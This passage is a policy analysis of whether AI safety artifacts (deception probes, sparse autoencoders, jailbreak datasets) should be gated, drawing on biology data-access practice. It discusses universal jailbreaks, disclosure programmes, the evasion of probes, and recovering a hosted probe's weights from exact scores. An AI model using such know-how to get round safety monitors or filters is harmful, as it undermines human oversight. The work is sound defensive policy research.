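Leaving data out can also make a model less useful. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that the most competitive AI systems learn from enormous amounts of general data, and that the main way to remove a capability is to exclude large parts of that data. Vaccine developers might need the same knowledge of viruses that security experts worry about.

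It is less clear whether withholding weights works. Withholding them prevents users from retraining a model on their own computers, but the AlphaFold 3 and ESM3 examples include no measurement of how much harder this makes misuse. The benefit also disappears if another developer releases an equally capable model.

### Objections and replies

Open science lets researchers check and build on each other's work, and academic careers reward it. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees writes that it took years to get them to value open software, and that most still wouldn't give a scientist much credit for a tool released only to approved users. Proponents of access controls reply that most data and tools would stay open. Bloomfield and colleagues add that controlling the most dangerous data could make it safer to release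 models openly, and *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* argues that easier data sharing can bring in more researchers. These replies address the overall loss of openness, but not the harm to the career of a scientist whose work falls in a restricted tier.

Officials can do harm by putting a dataset in too low a tier, because they can't retrieve it after release, or in too high a tier, because that delays useful research. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), by the same academic, examines one possible case. Scientists shared the first genome openly on 10 January 2020, and vaccine developers were using data on the virus before WHO declared a pandemic in March. Some of those data would probably have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4.

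Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this problem and would let expert panels lift restrictions during an outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how far the coronavirus would spread, and a panel might not have met in time. An automatic exception would be faster, but it would also open the data when they might be most useful to an attacker.

Another objection is that people can reconstruct restricted material from public sources, as some experts in Geneva believed they could with the H5N1 papers. Proponents respond that producing new laboratory data takes money and expertise, whereas code and computing power are increasingly easy to obtain. Controlling data at the source could therefore still be effective even if computing becomes cheap. That argument is strongest for large sets of measurements and weakest for a short list of mutations or a method that experts could guess. It also depends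 on other countries adopting similar rules, because a laboratory abroad could publish equivalent data.

Finally, many academic laboratories can't afford to control who uses their tools. They would have to pay for computing, legal advice and staff to check users, even after the grant that funded the tool had ended. Carter and Butchello want funders to provide cheap or free computing and pay for shared platforms. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a secure research platform that small laboratories could use, with user fees to help keep it running.

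*Know your scientist* (2026) proposes an easier first step, in which research institutions vouch for their own people, and tool hosts screen outputs and monitor for suspicious patterns. Hosts could require institutional vouching in their terms of service without waiting for a law. Vouching would take little work because institutions already know their staff. But NIH also relied on institutions to vouch for researchers, and Cleveland State's endorsement of Bryan Pesta didn't prevent him from misusing data.

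## How are probes, SAEs and jailbreak datasets shared now, and should they be gated?

Researchers can download many probes and SAEs without explaining who they are or why they want them. NIH checks far more before it releases a genetic dataset, and so does a DNA supplier before it fills an order for a dangerous sequence. Companies are more cautious about new jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic pay outsiders to find jailbreaks that could help someone build a weapon, but require them to keep their findings secret.

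### What developers have released

SAE developers have mostly chosen open release. Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope cover every layer of several models, while smaller releases cover a single layer. The interpretability company Goodfire released SAEs for two of Meta's models (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*, 2025), and Kroonen AI released one for a Qwen model (*Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, 2026).

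| SAE release | Coverage | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind) | Every layer of five Gemma 3 models | CC-BY-4.0 licence, under which anyone may reuse and share the files if they give credit |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Every layer of seven Qwen models | Qwen's own licence and a list of banned uses |
| Llama 3.3 70B SAE (Goodfire) | One layer | Meta's Llama 3.3 licence; safety researchers can email to request features that Goodfire removed |
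| Qwen 3.5 9B SAE (Kroonen AI) | One layer | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence |

A licence limits what people may do with a file, but it doesn't identify them. The Qwen team acknowledges in *Qwen-Scope* that interpretability research doesn't yet provide enough safeguards against misuse. It bans using the tools to interfere with a model's capabilities for anything except scientific research, or to produce violent, discriminatory or otherwise harmful content. Anyone who breaks these terms automatically loses permission to use the files, but the team can enforce this only if it finds out who they are. The terms are also vague. Much of the paper promotes SAEs as practical tools for developing models, but that use might not count as scientific research, and the project's owner reserves the right to interpret the terms.

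Goodfire removed features it considered harmful before releasing its SAEs. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) reports that the company removed about 30% of the features for the smaller Llama model and 3.5% for the larger one. These figures include "dead" features, which never activate, so the harmful share was lower. Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which came from the chatbot conversations in the training data.

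Safety researchers can ask Goodfire for the missing features, and the company evaluates each request. This resembles a data access committee, except that the company's own staff decide. The restriction may not stop a determined person, because Google DeepMind and others use the same conversation dataset, and someone with the Llama weights could train a new SAE on it.

Several teams have also published deception probes. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues shared the code and probe outputs for *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). Their probe for Llama 3.3 70B caught 95–99% of deceptive responses when set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, but they still considered it too weak to be a robust defence. The AI Safety Institute used the same method on a Chinese model for its *Apollo-Style Deception Probe for deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V3.2*, and warns that it hasn't found its probes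 reliable. Team RU's public repository, *RU White-Box Deception Probe (V47)*, contains the weights of a detector the team had submitted for evaluation.

These are research probes. A company that relies on a probe to protect a live product has more reason to keep it private.

WildJailbreak, a well-known older jailbreak dataset, is lightly gated. The Allen Institute for AI released it in 2024 behind a form on the model-sharing website Hugging Face. People get access automatically once they describe their intended use and accept guidelines on responsible use.

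### How a gate on Hugging Face works

Hugging Face lets the owner of a model or dataset require people to request access. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, a user must log in and agree to share their username and email address with the owner. The owner can also ask for details such as the user's company, country and intended use, or have the user tick a box to make a promise. The form is an intent attestation, and it can include the terms of a simple data use agreement.

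Approval is automatic by default, so anyone who submits the form gets the files immediately. If the owner switches to manual approval, users wait for a decision. If the owner rejects a request, the user can't apply again unless the owner resets it. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* describes the same kind of form and records for datasets.

Neither Hugging Face setting verifies that a user's name or employer is real. An owner can check credentials, but has to do so separately and then approve users by hand or with a script. Meta did something similar when it first released Llama 2, taking requests on its own website. Hugging Face also grants access only to individuals, not organisations, so a user may have no employer with anything at stake, unlike an applicant to NIH or UK Biobank.

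Organisations with a paid Hugging Face plan can put a single gate on a group of files. According to *Gating Group Collections*, one approval then covers everything in the group, including files added later. This saves time when the files are similar. But someone approved for a set of old jailbreaks would also get access to any working ones the owner added later, without another review.

Owners can also block users in the European Union, whom Hugging Face identifies by IP address. Users can hide their location with a virtual private network (VPN), so the block is more useful for complying with a licence than for stopping a determined user.

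After a download, the owner has a list of users' names, email addresses and request dates, which would help the owner contact people about a problem. The owner can also withdraw access at any time, which prevents further downloads but doesn't delete copies already on people's computers. UK Biobank had the same difficulty, despite its contracts.

A gate also loses most of its effect if someone posts an ungated copy. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user who had waited a long time for access to some of Meta's Llama models was advised to look for ungated copies that others had uploaded. Such copies don't necessarily breach Meta's licence, which allows redistribution under certain conditions. But a gate offers little protection if the licence lets approved users pass the file on.

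Some complaints about Hugging Face gates resemble those about data access committees. In *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, a user reports getting the model from Meta's website but being refused on Hugging Face. A reply in the thread explains that Meta's staff, not Hugging Face, decide these requests. In *Request for reconsideration / reset of rejected SAM 3.1 access*, liangzi001, an independent developer in China, asked Meta to review a rejection that came without a reason. Hugging Face allows owners to give a reason of up to 200 characters but doesn't require one. These are individual complaints about ordinary models, so they can't show how often gates turn away people with good reasons for access.

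### Comparing the three artifacts

Whether a file is worth gating depends on how much it would help an attacker and whether the attacker could easily get an equivalent. The ratings below are judgements based on the releases above and what is known about jailbreaks.

| Property | Safety probe | SAE | Jailbreak dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help to an attacker | Low, unless the probe protects a live service | Low to moderate | High while the prompts work |
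| Value to defenders | Moderate | Moderate, but disputed | High |
| Cost of rebuilding | Very low | Low for one layer, high for a full suite | Low for poorly defended models, higher for others |
| Needs the model's weights? | Yes | Yes | No |
| How fast it goes out of date | When the developer changes the model | With each new generation of models | Quickly, if the developer fixes the weakness |

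**Probes.** An attacker could study a probe to learn what it misses, but would also need the model's weights. Gemini's weights aren't public, so an attacker could do very little with one of Google's Gemini probes, and so could an independent researcher who wanted to check it. An open model's weights are available, but someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave the probe out instead of evading it.

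The main risk therefore arises when a company offers an open model as an online service and protects it with a published probe, because an attacker could examine both in private. Keeping that probe secret is sensible but may not provide much protection for long, because a probe can take little training. AlignmentResearch's *Diverse Deception Linear Probe*, for the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, was trained on about 8,000 examples for 1,000 steps. Collecting good examples is probably harder than the training, so the examples may deserve more protection than the probe's weights.

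**SAEs.** People can use an SAE to strengthen unwanted behaviour as well as to suppress it. The Qwen team first tried adjusting features to make a model produce better answers during training. This worked poorly on problems that needed precise reasoning, and the team concluded that bad behaviour is easier to induce than correct answers. The team then used an SAE to make models repeat themselves endlessly, and trained them not to. Endless repetition is harmless, but more dangerous behaviour might also be easier to induce than correct answers.

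However, anyone who can use an SAE this way already has the model's weights. CFG's *Beyond the binary*, a report from a European think tank, points out that people with the weights can retrain a model to weaken its safeguards at little cost. An SAE gives them another way to change the model, which might be more precise, but gating the SAE would not stop them from retraining the model, which is easier.

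The cost of rebuilding an SAE varies enormously. Kroonen AI trained its single-layer SAE in about four hours on one consumer graphics card. Qwen-Scope covers all 32 layers of a model of the same size, with four times as many features per layer. Even at four hours a layer, 32 layers would take

32 × 4 = 128 hours

or more than five days on that card, and the larger SAEs would take longer. Google DeepMind's suite required far more computing power. A gate on a small SAE would therefore delay a capable attacker by hours, while a gate on a large suite would mostly affect researchers who can't afford to train their own. Outsiders do sometimes build larger suites. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a newer Qwen model, using computer code as its training text.

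SAEs can remain useful after a developer fine-tunes a model. The Qwen team considers it reasonable in most situations to use a base model's SAEs to study later versions of that model. A new generation of models needs new SAEs. The value of SAEs to defenders is less certain than these large releases suggest, since Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says the team behind the release has given fundamental research on such tools a lower priority.

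**Jailbreak datasets.** The most worrying jailbreaks are "universal" ones, which get past a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that research by one of them combined simple public techniques to find tens to hundreds of these in two of four leading models. A skilled attacker could probably find their own for those two models. A published list would help more if the attacker lacked that skill or the model had better defences.

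Defenders benefit from the same prompts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. Once a developer has fixed a weakness, the prompts become much less useful to attackers but can still help researchers test other models. This makes a temporary restriction much more attractive than a permanent one. Open models are an exception because a developer can't update copies that people have already downloaded, so old jailbreaks may keep working.

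### Who wants openness, and who wants gates?

Google DeepMind and Goodfire both argue that open SAEs speed up research. Google DeepMind says outsiders' work with its first Gemma Scope suite, from 2024, encouraged it to release a second. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, competed against 18 other teams in a contest to detect AI lies. It says the wider community can now do such research because powerful open-weight models are available. Its detectors had to work on three model families, and the group examined hundreds of variants using more than 30 datasets. Few independent groups could do that if they had to apply separately for each file.

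Openness also lets other researchers check a result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported excellent scores for deception probes on one model. The AI Safety Institute followed their approach on another and didn't find the probes reliable. This doesn't contradict the original scores, since the models were different, but it is useful to anyone thinking of depending on such a probe.

Support for restrictions is strongest when a file exposes a weakness that developers haven't fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave favour much more transparency, but agree that researchers shouldn't post a powerful jailbreak on social media before the developer has had time to respond. OpenAI and Anthropic go further by restricting what participants in their reward programmes can say, even after a fix. CFG wants developers to release model weights only after showing that release is safe enough, because nobody can recall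 the copies. The same is true of copies of AI safety artifacts, but CFG's argument about dangerous capabilities mostly doesn't apply to them, because a probe or an SAE can do little without a model.

Goodfire takes a middle position, withholding some features and publishing the rest. McGrath and colleagues argued in December 2024 that open SAEs for the leading open models of the time wouldn't meaningfully increase risks such as biological attacks, because the models weren't capable enough. That argument holds only while the models remain that limited, and open models have improved greatly since then. The team promised to develop safety evaluations as its work progressed, and those evaluations would be a better basis for later releases than the original judgement.

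The arguments for releasing these artifacts and for withholding them both rest on reasoning and examples instead of measurements of what attackers did after artifacts were released or withheld. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. These reports are evidence that attackers want jailbreaks, but they don't establish that any of them used a published dataset or that a gate would have stopped them.

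There is some measured evidence of benefits to developers. In most of its tests, the Qwen team's SAE-based training more than halved how often models unexpectedly switched languages. But the team had built the SAEs itself, so the result shows the value of the SAEs but not of releasing them. A company that hosts a model could gather more direct evidence of the effects of release by counting how often users try a jailbreak before and after its publication. It would need to compare the change with the trend for similar prompts that stayed private.

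### Reporting a jailbreak privately

Someone who finds a dangerous jailbreak may want to tell the developer without publishing it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the options as of August 2026.

| Company | How to report a jailbreak | Conditions or problems |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A reward programme for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | The company must accept the researcher, who signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) covering prompts, outputs and findings |
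| Anthropic | A similar reward programme | The researcher needs consent to discuss even jailbreaks that the company has fixed |
| Anthropic | A separate programme for cyberattack jailbreaks of its Claude Fable 5 model | Open to anyone, with no NDA and no payment; the researcher can publish after agreeing on the timing, and can tell other affected companies |
| Google | Feedback buttons and a legal complaint form | Neither has a place to describe the method, and Google doesn't promise to act |
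| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | A safety email address | Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak in October 2025 and received only an automated reply |

Google has said that reward and disclosure programmes aren't the right solution for jailbreaks, because fixing them takes long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this. They also suggest that companies may ignore reports for fear that a written record could be used against them in court, which is a plausible incentive but doesn't prove any company's motive. Both know the system from experience: Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers. They would also benefit personally from better reporting channels.

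An NDA can protect the public by preventing someone from publishing a jailbreak before the company fixes it. But these NDAs have no end date, and they leave it unclear whether a researcher can warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Some researchers refuse to sign them and instead publish their findings on social media, so strict secrecy can lead to earlier disclosure. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market.

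Anthropic's cyber programme suggests that permanent secrecy isn't necessary. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute its openness to outside pressure. The US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch over an alleged jailbreak. Anthropic also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a shared scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks. Without one, companies grade reports by their own, often unpublished, rules and have an incentive to play down serious failures.

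Barton-Cooper and Gleave want NDAs to cover full prompts and harmful outputs but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a deadline. Researchers could also notify governments and other affected companies. For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse to check submitters' identities, grade their reports and notify every affected developer at once. It would set disclosure deadlines and publish statistics on how long fixes take. It might also host jailbreak datasets securely, so that several companies could train their safeguards on the same examples.

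The model for a jailbreak clearinghouse is the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process. The tool still depends on AI companies choosing to take part. Collecting many working jailbreaks in one place would also create a new risk, because a single theft could expose weaknesses in several companies' models.

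Temporary secrecy suits jailbreaks better than it suited the H5N1 papers, because a company that hosts its own model can often fix a jailbreak and then allow the researcher to publish. Telling the right authorities about a dangerous virus doesn't by itself make the details safe to publish a few months later.

### Verified access to sensitive uses

AI companies can also control who uses a model's riskier capabilities. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking capabilities and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave access to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. The programme vets users partly by selecting the organisations they work for. Because Anthropic keeps the weights, it can later cut off a customer's access, which would not be possible if the customer had downloaded the model. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities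 overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) reviews the public evidence on the model's hacking capabilities.

In 2025, Wybitul proposed a more detailed system that would match each user's verified credentials to categories of model output. Experts would divide a sensitive field into topics and decide what proof each one requires. In a biology example, anyone could ask about basic knowledge, but gene-editing instructions would require an identity check, and questions about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. When the model began to produce an answer in a restricted category, the system would check the user's credentials. It could then allow the answer, refuse it, or allow it with more detailed logging.

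The proposal addresses two opposite mistakes a model can make: refusing a vaccine researcher's reasonable question, and answering a series of innocent-looking questions that together help someone do harm. Wybitul argues that verification can safely reduce the first mistake if a company offers it only for questions the model would otherwise refuse. That depends on strict checks, because verification could give a dishonest person with genuine qualifications an answer that a blanket refusal would withhold.

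To reduce the second mistake, the company would have to restrict some questions that the model currently answers for everyone. Wybitul estimates the inconvenience by imagining a crude system that requires verification for every question about pathogens. Based on Anthropic's usage data, this would affect an estimated 0.85% of queries, while an existing type of safety filter wrongly refuses about 0.5%. The average burden would be small, but virologists would bear most of it, and someone without the right certificate might lose access to nearly everything they need for work.

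Nobody had tested the full system when Wybitul proposed it. The most practical version uses a separate filter to classify the model's answers. To keep responses fast, companies often make such filters less capable than the model, and attackers can exploit the difference. Another version would store sensitive knowledge in separate parts of the model, which only verified users could activate, but this was still theoretical.

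Wybitul also acknowledges that linking people's identities to their questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks. Researchers in countries without a recognised certificate would need another way to qualify, such as manual approval. That would bring back some of the delay and inconsistency that researchers face when they apply for genomic data.

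## Which practices carry over to AI safety artifacts?

Access controls in biology depend heavily on what the recipient stands to lose. A geneticist will need more data next year, a university depends on federal grants, and a pathogen laboratory can't operate without its registration. Many AI safety researchers have nothing comparable to lose because they work alone, on short fellowships, or in small nonprofits. A gatekeeper who bans one of them has no employer or public funder to put pressure on.

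The artifacts also differ from genomic data. A data access committee relies on participants' consent forms to decide which uses to allow, but nobody's consent limits the use of a probe or a jailbreak, so someone has to write the rules from scratch. Some artifacts are small enough to email. A linear probe with 4,000 weights takes up about 16 kilobytes. People who are refused an artifact may also be able to make a substitute. A competent programmer can train a simple probe or a small SAE in hours, whereas nobody rejected by UK Biobank could recruit and follow another 500,000 volunteers.

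Gatekeepers have an easier job with jailbreaks than with genetic data in one respect, because they can often stop keeping a jailbreak secret once the company has fixed it, whereas genetic data stay sensitive for the rest of a participant's life.

### Stated purposes and identity checks

Bryan Pesta's statement of purpose was useful to NIH mainly because it could be compared with what he published. Statements of purpose could work the same way for AI artifacts if they are specific enough for later evidence to contradict them. "Safety research" describes almost any use of a jailbreak dataset, including a dishonest one. A plan to test a named filter and publish its success rates is much easier to check. Developers could agree on a short list of permitted uses to set limits on use, as consent forms do in genomics.

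Some AI researchers already plan restrictions of this kind. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), a study of debates between language models, proposes gated release of its templates for arguing a model into a wrong answer, with a different licence for each access tier. The proposal does not include a working enforcement system.

Identity checks would now stop someone making claims as crude as Larry Wayne Harris's, but they miss borrowed accounts and insiders. They work best when the applicant has an employer who can confirm the details. For biological AI tools, Carter and Butchello would accept membership of a relevant group, or a reasonable explanation of the applicant's affiliation, as evidence of legitimacy. One of their interviewees wanted a person, not software, to weigh such evidence. People who control access to AI safety artifacts could similarly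 accept a public record of code and papers, a video call or a reference from an approved researcher. Some applicants may still not apply. Another interviewee said scientists might not want to identify themselves for fear that their research interests would make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

Any special route for researchers will also attract impostors. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists security research programmes among the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent Claude accounts. A gatekeeper could therefore start lesser-known applicants on a hosted service and consider letting them download artifacts once they have a record of responsible use.

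### Signatures, contracts and deletion

An institution's signature is valuable because the gatekeeper can punish the institution. UK Biobank banned whole hospitals, and the new US policy on synthetic DNA can count a researcher's violation against their employer. But institutions have to do a lot of work to be able to sign. Wake Forest CTSI announced in *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (October 2025) that the American university had paused its researchers' access to dbGaP and similar repositories while it worked to meet NIH's new security standards, which include 110 complex controls. A university can probably meet those standards eventually, but a two-person nonprofit probably can't.

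The vouching scheme in *Know your scientist*, which is modelled on banks' checks on their customers, relies on research institutions, so independent AI researchers would need another kind of sponsor. A fellowship programme or professional association could vouch for them. The sponsor would need to risk a penalty, most simply the loss of its other members' access. The penalty should be heavy enough that sponsors don't vouch for just anyone, but not so heavy that they vouch only for people they already know.

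The contract is easy to adapt, but it has to forbid redistribution, which the Gemma Scope 2 licence allows. It also has to cover what people make from the file. NIH bars researchers from sharing generative models trained on its controlled data, and a contract for jailbreak prompts would need a similar rule for reworded prompts. If that rule is too broad, researchers won't be able to publish filters they trained on the prompts, and those filters may be the best reason for sharing the prompts. Carter and Butchello say no standard licence exists for biological AI tools, and several of their interviewees wanted one. A common template for AI artifacts would likewise save small teams legal fees.

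UK Biobank found that renewal forms and promises of deletion can't show what is still on someone's laptop, and they are even less useful for a file of a few kilobytes. For AI safety artifacts, the renewal date could be more useful if the gatekeeper had to justify keeping the file restricted. If the developer has fixed the jailbreak or retired the model, the restriction should normally end.

### Hosted use and output checks

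Researchers who work on a secure platform have no copy to lose, as long as someone checks what they export. This may restrict AI researchers less than geneticists, because many experiments with a probe or a jailbreak dataset only need to return a number. A researcher could send prompts to a hosted probe and get back scores, or submit a filter and learn how many hidden jailbreaks it missed. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, already splits its AILuminate safety test in a similar way, with 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private prompts for the official test in each language. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* also leaves out the names of the systems tested, which protects vulnerable products but keeps customers from knowing which ones to avoid.

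SAEs are harder to host because researchers often want to read and change activations throughout a model with their own code. Google DeepMind offers a browser demo of Gemma Scope 2 but also lets people download the files. A platform without downloads would limit researchers to the tools it supported, as UK Biobank's does.

Output checks need the most redesign. A reviewer at UK Biobank can look for a table with one row per participant, but with AI artifacts even a single number can give something away. Suppose that a platform hosts a linear probe for an open-weight model and returns exact scores. The user has the model, so they can work out the average activations x̄ for any prompt. Before the probe squeezes its result into the range from 0 to 1, which the user can reverse, each score gives one equation:

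score = w·x̄ + b

The probe has 4,000 unknown weights in w and one unknown constant, b. A user who gets scores for 4,001 suitably varied prompts can therefore solve for the whole probe without downloading the file. Returning rounded scores or only yes-or-no answers makes this much slower. If the model is closed, the user doesn't know x̄ and can't use this method, although they could still train an imitation of the probe.

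For jailbreaks, the platform should return success rates only for large groups of prompts, much as NIH's All of Us programme bars findings about fewer than 20 people. It should generally withhold full transcripts, because a model's reply may quote the prompt.

### Audits and shared sanctions

GAO criticised NIH for not auditing researchers' security proactively, but inspecting AI researchers' computers would achieve less than inspecting pathogen laboratories. An inspector could check passwords and sharing settings but couldn't rule out that someone had copied a small file elsewhere.

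Logs from a hosted service are more useful because they record what people did with the artifact. A gatekeeper could compare a random sample of logs with users' stated purposes. Some of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought that even the number or pattern of a user's queries could reveal unusual activity. Someone should also audit the gatekeepers. Much as NIST tested DNA suppliers, an auditor could send the same invented applicants to several AI gatekeepers and see which ones approve them.

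Sanctions are weak if they block access to only one source. NIH can suspend a researcher from all its controlled repositories, but AI developers control access separately, so an applicant rejected by one can try another, as a customer can with DNA suppliers. Anthropic shares technical signs of fraud with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. A shared list of people who had broken their contracts would go further, but it could let one company exclude a critic from the whole field. Each entry should include evidence and an expiry date, and the person should be able to respond before other gatekeepers see it. The list should leave out people who were only refused access, since many refusals are for incomplete forms or missing credentials.

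### Marked copies, canary strings and query limits

**Marked copies** contain a hidden identifier for each recipient, so a leaked file can be traced to its source. *NCorr-FP* (2025) describes a method for data tables. The method changes some values using a secret key and the recipient's ID, while keeping the table statistically similar to the original. After a leak, software scores how well the leaked copy matches each recipient's identifier and flags anyone whose score passes a threshold as a suspected source.

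Marking each recipient's copy would suit some artifacts better than others. An SAE has millions of numbers in which to hide a mark, while a linear probe has only a few thousand. Jailbreak datasets are awkward to mark because a small change to a prompt may stop it from working, and a recipient can reword the prompts before posting them. *ZK-Trace* (2026) points out that proving ownership, identifying a recipient and surviving changes to a model are separate abilities. Some marks carry over to a new model trained to imitate the original, but don't reveal who leaked the original.

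Recipients can also combine their copies to weaken the marks that identify them. *ZK-Trace* uses codes designed to identify these recipients, but *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that such codes can do so only after the combined version has been made. It cites studies in which combining copies of an image generator weakened the marks but kept image quality high. Its own method makes combined copies unusable, but it is designed for image generators and would need separate testing on probes and SAEs.

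A watermark may not deter a careless recipient. Dataconomy reports that the head of the French AI company Mistral confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access had leaked one of its older models. The leaked version had a watermark but still spread.

**Canary strings** are unique pieces of text that dataset creators add so that AI developers can recognise the dataset and exclude it from training. If a model later reproduces the string, its training data probably included the dataset or a page that quoted the string. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) warns that the strings work only if developers know about them and act on them. A person who leaks a file can also delete the string.

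Developers don't always use canaries. *Reasons to care about canary strings* reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced canary strings, and that Google has chosen not to filter for them. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini replied that Google searches for the benchmark questions themselves, which also catches copies without a canary. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that four widely used benchmarks have no canary.

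A canary string that appears only in a restricted file could show that the file had leaked into a model's training data. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test for discrimination by AI agents, comes close to this by attaching a canary to every item in its unpublished set. But its public repository contains the same string, so a model that reproduces it may have learned it there. A separate, secret string for the unpublished set would avoid this problem. *Excess Separability* suggests holding back a random share of the jailbreaks in a test and releasing them only to people who agree not to redistribute them. If a model resists the public jailbreaks much better than the reserved ones, it has probably trained on the public ones.

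**Query limits** are meant to stop a user from extracting too much from a hosted service. Anthropic reports that three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on its answers. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which might not look excessive. When Anthropic banned an account, another replaced it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, enough to recover the 4,000-weight probe described above with fewer than one query per account on average.

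Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its service was open to far more people than a research gate would be. Still, limits per account offer little protection when accounts are easy to create. Those who run a research gate should set limits for each verified person or sponsor, and look for similar queries from people who seem unconnected.

### Who should run the gate?

The company that made an artifact usually knows the most about its risks, and may be the only one able to host the artifact. But the company has a reason to turn away a researcher who hopes to show that its safeguard doesn't work. Even if the company is honest, critics it refuses will suspect its motives.

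Better technology doesn't remove this conflict of interest. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes software from the nonprofit OpenMined that lets outsiders study a company's AI systems while protecting confidential information. In deployments up to then, the company could approve or deny every research question. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) similarly reports that academic partnerships with AI companies typically involve tight constraints and corporate approval.

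Restricting outsiders' access can make a safeguard look better than it is. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), companies typically give outside evaluators limited access, information and time, and wider access would help evaluators catch problems they now miss. The paper describes leaks by evaluators as unlikely but possible, and suggests precautions such as dividing duties between people and appointing a liaison.

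European rules for social media offer a model in which an outside body decides who gets access. Researchers who wanted platforms' internal data used to rely on what the companies chose to share. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, independent national authorities now decide which researchers qualify, according to *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) from Coimisiún na Meán, Ireland's media regulator. A platform can suggest how to provide the data, but the authority decides, under the detailed rules on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. A proposed US law would have the National Science Foundation, a public research funder, vet projects in a similar way.

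Tech Policy Press' *What the X fine reveals about data access under Article 40* reports that the EU rules also require an institutional affiliation only for access to non-public data, and that platforms can't refuse researchers access to public data solely because they lack one. Access controls for AI safety artifacts could similarly ask for a sponsor only when the artifact is risky enough.

An outside gatekeeper can be slow or strict. Officials were still meeting platforms in May 2026 to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) draw lessons for other applicants from their own rejected request in *If at first you don’t succeed*. A process this slow would be of little use for a jailbreak that a company might fix within weeks.

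*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would have regulators, not developers, run tiers of access to advanced AI in general. For safety artifacts, a lighter arrangement seems more practical. The developer could rate an artifact's danger, host it and approve routine requests. An outside panel would decide whenever the developer wanted to refuse someone or the applicant planned to test the developer's own safeguards. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose for jailbreak reports could run such a panel. It would need funding, since Carter and Butchello's interviewees expected even a platform for biological tools to be expensive to maintain. They also warned that some foreign researchers might struggle to use a platform run by the US government.

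Refused applicants need a way to appeal. Otherwise the gatekeeper is the only judge of its own rules, as GISAID was. The gatekeeper for an AI artifact should give a specific reason for each refusal and let the applicant correct mistakes. A reviewer who wasn't involved in the refusal should then decide the appeal by a fixed date. The reviewer could also grant limited access, such as hosted queries, to an applicant they wouldn't trust with a download.

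The contract should also guarantee researchers the right to publish unfavourable results, as long as they leave out working prompts until the company has had time to fix the problem. If the gatekeeper published its refusals, the reasons for them and its waiting times, outsiders could check whether critics fared worse than other applicants.

### When is a gate justified?

All of this takes money and delays research, so a developer should first decide whether the file needs a gate at all. A gate is justified when the misuse it prevents, after allowing for rebuilding and other copies, outweighs the research it prevents or delays:

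M × b × (1 − r) > D

- **M** is the harm that people would do with the file over a given period if the developer released it openly.
- **b** is the share of that harm that would come from people whom the gate keeps from getting the file. Impostors, insiders and leaks all reduce it.
- **r** is the share of the blocked harm that would happen anyway, because attackers would rebuild the file, find another copy or use a different method.
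- **D** is the value of the research that the gate prevents or delays, including defences that arrive late, plus the cost of running the gate.

As an invented example, suppose that M is 100 on some common scale and b is 0.8. The gate prevents 64 units of harm if r is 0.2 but only 4 if r is 0.95, so a strict gate achieves little when attackers can easily replace the file.

Nobody can reliably estimate M or D, so the test can't settle close cases. It is more useful when r is close to 1, and a team can investigate whether it is by trying to rebuild the artifact and recording the cost. Developers can also use the test to compare one level of control with the next. For example, vetting has to prevent enough more misuse than a click-through form to justify the added delay.

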